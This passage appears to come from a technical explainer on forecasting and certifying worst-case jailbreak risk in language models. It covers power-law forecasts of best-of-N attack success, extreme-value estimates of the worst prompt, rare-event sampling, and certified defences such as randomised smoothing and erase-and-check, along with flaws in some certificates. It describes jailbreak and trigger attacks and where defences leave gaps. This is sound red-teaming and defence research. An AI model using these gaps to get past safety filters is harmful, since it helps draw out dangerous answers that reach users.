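The power law comes from the hardest goals. After $N$ attempts, the attacker has probably achieved most goals with $\theta$ well above $1/N$ and few with $\theta$ well below it. Under a Beta distribution, the share of goals with $\theta$ below a small value $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^\alpha$, so the share still unachieved after $N$ attempts is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. With a larger $\alpha$, there are fewer very hard goals and the unachieved share falls faster.

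To make a forecast, the red team makes $n$ attempts at each goal and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best explain the number of successes per goal. It then scales up from the success rate it measured:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose an attacker achieves 40% of the goals within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3. After 10,000 attempts, the share of goals not achieved should fall from 60% to $0.6 \times 0.01^{0.3} \approx 15\%$, so the forecast for ASR@10,000 is about 85%. The forecast would be 76% if $\alpha$ were 0.2 and 90% if it were 0.4.

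The number of attempts needed to reach a target is much more sensitive to $\alpha$. In the same example, reaching 95% would take about 400,000 attempts at each goal if $\alpha$ is 0.3, but about 25 million if $\alpha$ is 0.2. A red team can estimate $\alpha$ better by testing more goals. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of $\alpha$ varied least with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

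Researchers observed the pattern before they had this explanation for it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted the curve $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$ to results from several models and used it to predict success rates from a tenth of the samples. When the success rate is close to 100%, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is almost equal to $1-\text{ASR}$, so the two formulas nearly agree, with $b$ corresponding to $\alpha$.

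### How well the success-rate forecasts hold up

Feng and colleagues tested their formula on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They collected 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true success rates, then predicted ASR@1000 from random samples of 100 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler baseline, which puts each request's observed success rate $\theta$ into $1-(1-\theta)^N$, was off by 12.04 points on average. The baseline is too low because it predicts that any request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

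The table shows the results against GPT-4.1-mini with the HarmBench classifier as judge.

| Attack | Fitted $\alpha$ | Baseline forecast | Beta forecast | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes from a trained model (ADV-LLM) | 0.16 | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Random changes to letters | 0.37 | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Rewording by a reasoning model (Jailbreak-R1) | 0.99 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

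ADV-LLM succeeded more often than random changes to letters on a single attempt, but by 15 attempts the random changes succeeded more often. A red team that chose between the two attacks based on single attempts would have picked the weaker one for an attacker willing to try many times.

Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, including the least accurate, which predicted 82.5% when the measured rate was 88.6%. Underestimating is the more dangerous error for a developer. The Beta distribution passed tests of fit for nine of the combinations. In the others, an unusually large share of requests tended to succeed almost always or almost never.

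The formula implies that ASR@N eventually reaches 100%, which is wrong if the attack can never achieve some of the goals. If a share $\pi$ of the goals is impossible, the curve levels off at $1-\pi$. In the example with a forecast of 85%, the true figure could never exceed 80% if 20% of the goals were impossible. A hundred attempts will almost certainly show no successes on a goal that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, so they cannot distinguish it from an impossible one.

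*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested the Beta forecast over a longer range. The attack added random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. Forecasts based on up to 100 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests were compared with results from 10,000 versions of each. On two small Qwen models, the forecast share of requests for which no version had succeeded was typically off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. An error of that size matters little when 0.1% of requests remain, but if the forecast is 10%, a factor of 1.9 either way gives a range of about 5% to 19%.

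Biroli's own five-parameter model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. It assumes that $\log\theta$ roughly follows a bell curve across requests, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent rises with $N$ instead of staying fixed. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. A rising exponent would make power-law forecasts too low for large $N$, as most of Feng and colleagues' were. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, results for some models, such as GPT-4o, also curved slightly away from the fitted line in the attacker's favour.

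Halder et al. (2026) had reported that at large $N$ the failure rate switches from a power law to a much faster exponential fall. Biroli attributes the switch to the limited number of requests. With $P$ requests, the failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}(1-\theta_i)^N,$$

and once the attacker has achieved nearly all of them, only the term for the hardest request matters. That term falls exponentially. When Biroli took larger subsets of the 400 requests, the switch came later. It therefore depends on the hardest request someone happened to include, and a harder one outside the test set could survive much longer.

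Forecasts also include the judge's false positives. In Biroli's experiment, a blind human check of answers from one Qwen model found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. The five-parameter model extrapolated well with either judge. A forecast can therefore accurately predict how often a judge will flag answers without predicting how often the model gives harmful ones.

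### The worst of many different prompts

Users send many different prompts, and a developer may want to know how dangerous the worst of them will be. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the elicitation probabilities of a small random sample. They convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and has no upper limit, so a straight line can describe how it grows.

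The reason to expect a straight line comes from *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the largest draw approaches one of three standard forms as the number of draws increases. Jones and colleagues assume the form known as the Gumbel distribution. The share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, then falls exponentially at high scores:

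$$\log S(\psi) = b - a\psi.$$

Setting $S(\psi)$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds:

$$\psi_n = \frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The score therefore rises by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the sample, extend the line, and convert the result back into a probability.

To illustrate the calculation with two points, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01. The last two rows are forecasts.

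| Share of prompts above this value | Elicitation probability $p$ | $-\log p$ | Score $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.046 | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 | 2.05 | −0.72 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds about 0.41 to the score, which multiplies $-\log p$ by about two-thirds. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and found none that worked much more than 1% of the time should then expect the worst of 100,000 to work about 13% of the time.

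Small changes in the data can change this forecast a lot. If the one-in-1,000 value were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.04. If it were 0.02, the forecast would be 0.29. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, that value depends on about one prompt, so the real method uses ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, and used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest, was too low 72% of the time.

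The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even large relative errors were small in absolute terms. Forecasts from larger samples were more accurate, and 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

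The probability of one exact sentence understates the danger, since a model can give the same information in many different words. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted those containing a key piece of information. Their predictions for the worst of up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that the worst prompt in the sample would remain the worst. The errors may be smaller than in the earlier test partly because the probabilities were higher, which leaves less room for error.

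The forecasts can also help a red team choose its attacker model. With a fixed amount of computation, the team can generate many prompts with a model that uses little computation per prompt, or fewer with a model that uses more. Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to predict which option would find a worse prompt in 223 comparisons. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. When the true difference between the options was more than a hundredfold, they were right 79% of the time.

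A low worst-query risk doesn't rule out harm in a large deployment. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk separately from worst-query risk, using the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities.

### What the fits assume

Both forecasts require independent attempts from an unchanged distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that repeating a fixed prompt to a model that always gives the same answer counts as only one attempt, however large $N$ is. As a check, it recommends dividing the number of distinct answers per goal by $N$. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in its main experiments.

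Even answers that differ may not be equally useful. Biroli distinguishes between altering a prompt again and sampling another answer to the same version. For the two Qwen models, the fitted model implies that sampling the same version starts to help less after roughly six to nine answers. A forecast for $N$ attempts therefore needs to specify which kind of attempt it counts.

An attacker who learns from the replies doesn't make independent draws, because $\theta$ can rise from one attempt to the next. Jones and colleagues considered only non-adaptive attackers and did not test deployment prompts that come from a different source than the evaluation prompts. Their longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would cover six orders of magnitude, and their results provide no direct evidence about whether the line stays straight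 that far.

The most serious difficulty is a separate cluster of rare prompts. Suppose the developer's forecast of 0.13 is right for ordinary prompts, but one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply 90% of the time. A sample of 1,000 would miss all such prompts 99% of the time. The ten highest scores and the fitted line would then be the same as if the cluster didn't exist. Yet 100,000 prompts in use would have a 63% chance of including at least one. A planted trigger is an extreme case, because it may never occur in the distribution that the red team samples.

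The straight line can't give an upper limit on the true maximum either. If the line slopes upwards, the forecast approaches 1 as $n$ grows, whatever the data. In the example, it reaches 0.76 at ten billion prompts and is practically 1 for the $4 \times 10^{67}$ strings of 15 tokens. The model's true maximum might be 0.2, but the formula can't represent that.

### CLEVER and the estimated bound

Researchers on image classifiers had already tried using extreme-value theory to estimate a worst case. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates how much an attacker must change an image before a network mislabels it. If the correct label leads another by a margin $g$, and a small change of size $d$ can reduce that lead by at most $Ld$, then no change smaller than

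$$\frac{g}{L}$$

can make the other label win. With the true $L$, this is a proof. But $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, here the steepest slope anywhere near the image, and people rarely know it.

CLEVER estimates it instead. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the program measures the slope of the lead at random points around the image and uses extreme-value theory to estimate the steepest slope from these samples. It repeats this for each wrong label and reports the smallest result. The original paper found that the scores agreed well with the sizes of the changes attacks needed.

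Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A successful attack gives an upper limit on the smallest change that fools the network, but a security guarantee needs a lower limit. Gradient masking makes attacks overestimate the change they need, and Goodfellow showed that it makes CLEVER overestimate it too.

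A network that rounds each pixel before processing it is a simple example. Its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Random points almost always land where the slope is zero, so the estimate of $L$ is zero and the network appears impossible to fool. But a tiny change that crosses a jump could still alter the label. Agreement between CLEVER and gradient attacks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the same masking can mislead both.

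Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). When a network transforms its input in a way that has no usable gradient, they calculate the slopes using an approximation of that transformation that has one. In the rounding example, this could reveal how sensitive the rest of the network is. The method addresses a source of masking that the analyst knows about, but the score is still estimated from random points, which could miss a narrow steep region elsewhere.

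### Estimating rare failures directly

Other methods estimate the probability of a rare failure by steering sampling towards it instead of extending a curve. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a model that always picks its most likely next token. They want to estimate the probability that a random input makes the model pick a particular token, when that probability is too small for plain sampling to detect.

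One of their approaches is *importance sampling*. The program draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ that favours the rare output, then corrects for the bias by weighting each input by how likely it was under the original distribution $P$:

$$\Pr_P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

For instance, if $Q$ makes every failing input a million times as likely, each failure counts as one millionth of a failure. The method is unbiased if $Q$ can produce every failing input, but its estimate is zero if the program finds no failures.

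Another approach works on the model's activations, the numbers inside the network. Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition splits the activation from each of $n$ inputs into two parts, then recombines the parts to create $n^2$ artificial activations. This provides many more chances of finding a rare output. But the method assumes that the two parts vary independently, and in real activations they may not.

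*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The program gives each sample a score for how close it is to failure and sets rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which marks failure itself. With $L_0$ low enough to include every sample,

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(\text{score} \ge L_k \mid \text{score} \ge L_{k-1}).$$

At each level, the program discards the samples below the threshold, copies the survivors, and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that puts a copy below the threshold. If one sample in ten passes each of nine levels, the estimated probability of passing all nine is $10^{-9}$. With 1,000 samples per level, the program needs thousands of samples plus the random changes, instead of billions of samples.

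Webb and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in 2019. The method is harder to apply to text because words can't change by small amounts, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts it to activations. The paper compares the adapted method with Wu and Hilton's methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, came from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight distributions.

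Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Multilevel splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from one output to another. Some of its estimates were far too low because the program draws activations from a fitted distribution whose tails didn't match those of the real distribution well enough.

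When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, splitting did better than quadratic logit decomposition on two of the models and about as well on the third. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition, even though it is less accurate, because it tends to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it.

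These experiments used very small models and a failure defined by a single token, so they are only weak evidence about harmful answers from a large model. Splitting also needs scores that rise as the search gets closer to a failure, so it would do no better than random search on the earlier set of 10,000 prompts with a single bad one.

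## Proving an upper limit on the worst case

A search gives a number that the true maximum cannot be below. A proof can give one that it cannot be above. If $U$ is a certified bound on the harm score over the whole prompt set, then

$$m \le M \le U,$$

so the gap, $M - m$, is at most $U - m$. If a search finds a prompt that scores 0.02 and a proof shows that no prompt scores above 0.05, the search has missed at most 0.03.

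The distance between $m$ and $U$ is the amount by which the search falls short of the true worst case plus the amount by which the proof overestimates it. On one of the digit networks that Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly, an attack had found errors on 39.22% of images, and an earlier proof had limited the error to 62.49%. The attack could therefore have missed up to 23.27 percentage points. The exact error was 48.98%, so the attack had missed 9.76 points and the earlier proof had overestimated the error by 13.51.

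### Complete verification

A complete verifier gives a definite answer if it has enough time. It divides the possible inputs into groups and calculates an upper limit on the score in each group. It discards any group whose limit is acceptable, splits the others into smaller groups and repeats. It stops when it finds a bad input or has no groups left.

The solver that Tjeng and colleagues used divides the problem into cases by whether the network's rectified linear units are on or off. It first calculates the range of values that can reach each unit, to find which units could be either on or off. Each of those needs a yes-no variable. The solver then temporarily lets these variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and much easier. The answer is a valid upper limit because the easier problem allows everything the real network can do, and more. If the limit is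 too high, the solver splits the cases into two groups, one where a chosen unit is on and one where it is off.

The time needed to prove a limit depends heavily on how the developer trained the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same design and 4,804 units each. The first was trained to lower a proved limit on its loss, and the second had ordinary adversarial training. The first had about 121 undecided units per image and took 3.5 seconds to check, while the second had 546 and took 136 seconds. A developer who wants a proof may therefore have to plan for it during training.

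Language models are far larger, and the method also requires every layer to be piecewise linear, which self-attention isn't.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation takes much less computation because it doesn't split anything. It carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes $b + \sum_i w_i z_i$, and each input $z_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The unit's highest possible value is

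$$b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i l_i,$$

and swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the lowest. The two results become the range for the next layer, and the last layer's range gives the bound.

The bound is often loose because the method does not track how the units depend on each other. Suppose two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is $f = h_1 - h_2$, which is always 0. The method uses only the fact that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so it allows for $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$ together and gives an upper limit of 1. Splitting the range of $x$ in half lowers the limit to 0.5, and splitting it into 100 pieces lowers it to 0.01. But splitting each of 20 separate inputs into 100 pieces would make $10^{40}$ combinations, too many to check.

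Huang and colleagues applied the method to their text classifiers. A classifier represents each text as a point in a space with many dimensions, and swapping one letter or word moves the text to another point. They tripled the length of each move. The region between the resulting points contains every text with up to three swaps, along with many points that match no text. If the lowest possible score for the correct label in this region is above the highest possible score for any other label, no combination of up to three swaps can change the label the classifier chooses. This check takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice, however many texts the region contains.

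On normally trained classifiers, the limits were too loose to be much use. Huang and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to do well even in the worst case that the ranges allowed. These are the "verifiable" classifiers that did best under exhaustive testing. The accuracy proven from the ranges alone can be no higher than the accuracy found by exhaustive testing. Compared with normal training, this method lowered accuracy on unchanged texts by 1.9 to 5.6 percentage points.

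For the reviews with typos, worst-case accuracy rose from 10.3% to 73.1% while ordinary accuracy fell by 5.6 points, which seems a good trade if anyone is likely to attack the classifier. But these classifiers had a single convolutional layer, and Huang and colleagues expect the ranges to become looser in deeper networks.

A failed proof is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. When Tjeng and colleagues compared several approximate proof methods with exact answers, the best one certified the networks against less than half of the change they could withstand.

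### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to a model's internals, so it can work on models of any size. The developer makes many randomly altered copies of each prompt, runs the model on all of them and averages the results. The guarantee applies to this averaged system, not to the original model.

For example, suppose a detector returns 1 if it flags a prompt as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Each altered copy hides every token with probability $\beta$, and $g(x)$ is the share of copies of prompt $x$ that the detector flags. An attacker replaces $d$ tokens of a harmful prompt $x$ to produce $x'$. With probability $\beta^d$, all $d$ replaced tokens are hidden, and the copy is one that $x$ could equally have produced. The attacker can affect only the other copies, so

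$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1-\beta^d).$$

If the detector flags 99% of the copies of $x$ and $\beta$ is 0.5, it must flag at least $0.99 - 0.75 = 24\%$ of the copies after any two replacements. The averaging ensures that similar prompts have similar scores, so the developer doesn't have to assume it. Tests on copies of a single prompt can therefore support a claim about billions of neighbouring prompts that nobody tried.

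The developer can only estimate $g(x)$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a million copies of each of 50 harmful requests and a 99% confidence limit for each request. At that confidence level, the expected number of wrong certificates among the 50 is at most 0.5.

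Their detectors were language models instructed to recognise harmful requests. With a type of smoothing that replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the request for the GPT-4o detector and 1.54 for the Llama-3-8B detector. In a separate test of added text, which left the first ten tokens unchanged, the Llama certificates covered 6.41 replaced tokens in the rest of the prompt.

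These results depend on a very low threshold. The averaged detector treats a prompt as harmful if it flags more than 0.0046% of the copies, or about one in 22,000. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10%, the certified number of tokens fell to zero in the configurations they checked. This is because, under the formula for hidden tokens with $\beta = 0.1$, even a perfect score on the original request guarantees only 10% after one replacement.

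Such a low threshold may be impractical, because the developer would need to run the detector on about 65,000 copies of each prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flagged copy at that rate. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts but did not independently estimate how often it would block ordinary users.

They also proved that no method can guarantee more if its only information about the model is $g(x)$. A stronger certificate would need further information, such as a limit on how sharply the detector's output can change.

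### Erase-and-check

There is a simpler method for attacks that add text to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on every version of it with up to $d$ tokens removed. If the filter flags any of these, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

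Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request, and $d$ is 20. When the procedure removes the last 15 tokens, it recovers the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the procedure must flag the attacker's prompt, whatever the 15 tokens are. If the system refuses every flagged prompt, the true maximum for that request is zero over all suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

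The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives the number needed for a prompt that is 50 tokens long when it arrives.

| Where the added tokens may be | Up to 3 added tokens | Up to 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 148 | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20,876 | about $10^{14}$ |

Text added at the end takes few checks because there is only one way to remove a given number of tokens. Scattered tokens could be in any positions, so the procedure has to try every combination. For up to three, that is

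$$1 + 50 + \binom{50}{2} + \binom{50}{3} = 1 + 50 + 1{,}225 + 19{,}600 = 20{,}876.$$

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, checking a prompt for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds on average, even with DistilBERT, a small, fast filter. Checking only a random sample of the shortened versions is faster but loses the guarantee, because the sample may omit the version with all the added tokens removed.

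The guarantee also covers only the harmful requests that the filter catches. A filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful requests, so the certificate did not cover the other 8%. A DistilBERT filter caught all 120 of its test requests, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 2.5% on its miss rate for requests from the same source. The test requests came from the same collection as its training examples, so it could do much worse on requests from elsewhere.

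Extra checks give the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With up to 20 tokens removed from the end, the Llama 2 version still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly, but its accuracy fell faster when it had to check for blocks anywhere in the prompt.

### Certificates that depend on further assumptions

SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers. If each copy independently has a probability $\alpha$ of drawing a harmless answer, the chance that at least half of $N$ copies do so is

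$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With five copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this is 94%. The certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates $\alpha$ by assuming that an attack always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) objects that this rarely holds in practice. In its tests, attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but did not stop working at a fixed point. The paper therefore assumes only that attacks fail with at least a certain probability. This is more realistic, but the probability comes from known attacks, and a new attack might survive changes better.

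Two papers from 2026 claim broader guarantees, but both have problems. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify Llama-3 against a limited number of token changes in the user's text. Each copy keeps a random $k$ of the $N$ tokens, and the copies vote on whether to refuse. If the attacker changes $R$ tokens, a copy contains none of them with probability

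$$P_0 = \binom{N-R}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The attacker can influence all the remaining copies, so the share of votes for refusal can fall by $1 - P_0$. To guarantee that a majority still refuses, that share has to start above $1.5 - P_0$. The condition printed in the paper is too weak because it requires only a share above $1 - P_0$. Suppose each copy keeps half of the tokens, 51% of the copies vote to refuse, and the attacker changes one token. The printed condition certifies the prompt, but the changed token appears in half of the copies. If those copies all voted to refuse before the change and none did after it, only 1% of all copies would still refuse.

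Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result doesn't depend on the formula, but it comes from a search for attacks, so it doesn't prove an upper limit on the worst case.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) extend certificates to conversations in which the attacker may edit up to five characters in each message. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the probability that a conversation stays safe through the next message is always at least $p$, it stays safe for $k$ messages with probability at least $p^k$. For $p = 0.95$, this bound falls to 60% after 10 messages and 8% after 50.

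To improve on this, Liu and colleagues assume that, whatever the allowed attacker does, each message has a probability of at least $\beta$ of leaving the conversation both safe and not much closer to becoming unsafe. The bound is then $\beta^k$. They describe this as better when $\beta$ is greater than $p$, which is impossible under their own definitions. Being safe is one of the two conditions, so the probability of being safe is at least $\beta$, and $\beta$ is never greater than the worst-case value of $p$.

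They also estimate the main quantities from samples, so Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER, that an estimated bound proves nothing, applies here too. They point out that the models stayed safe more often than the bound required, even under an attack that gradually steers the conversation. But a weak attack would produce the same result whether or not the bound was valid.

### Harmful requests have no exact description

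A proof needs an exact rule for which prompts belong to $X$. "This sentence with up to 20 tokens added to the end" is such a rule, but "any request for help making a toxic gas" isn't. An attacker who rewords the request may change every token without changing its meaning, and the certificates then don't cover the new prompt.

Counting changed tokens can't produce a guarantee that covers most ways to reword a request. Chen and colleagues point out that a request may be harmful only because it combines a particular action with a particular target. Replacing those two tokens can make it harmless, so a detector that judged meaning correctly could not flag every prompt within two changes of the original. From their own reading of the 50 requests, they estimate that such a detector could tolerate 2.12 changes on average. The GPT-4o certificate is already close to this limit, at 2.02, yet it covers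 hardly any rewordings.

Certificates are still useful against the attacks they cover. If erase-and-check is certified for added endings of up to 20 tokens, GCG can't get a request that the filter recognises as harmful past it with an ending that short, however long GCG runs. The red team can then focus on rewordings and multi-turn conversations.

### Restricting the prompts or the answers

A developer can also limit the possible prompts until there are few enough to test them all. Suppose a customer-service system replaces its text box with menus for 50 products, 20 problems and 10 languages, which leaves 10,000 possible prompts. The developer can generate one answer to each, have people check them all and store the approved answers. The worst case is then known, unless the checkers made mistakes.

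Such a set grows quickly if users get any freedom. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, a film review had at most 206 versions with one typo allowed, 21,116 with two and 1,436,026 with three. A text box that accepts 15 tokens would again allow all the $4 \times 10^{67}$ possible strings.

Restricting the model's answers still lets users type anything. If the model can only choose from 200 approved replies, it can't write instructions for a weapon, even in response to a planted trigger. But a harmless reply can become dangerous in context, such as "yes" when a user asks whether two chemicals are safe to mix. The choice of reply can also carry information. Two replies in a row allow 40,000 combinations, more than enough to reveal a four-digit PIN that the model has access to.

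Both restrictions remove most of what makes a language model useful, since a system with 200 replies can't draft a letter or find an error in a program. Letting the model write freely but limiting the actions it can take preserves more of its usefulness. If ordinary software rejects every refund above $50 and allows only one per customer, no prompt can make the model refund a customer more than $50, as long as the software works. This doesn't limit the harm that the model's writing could do.
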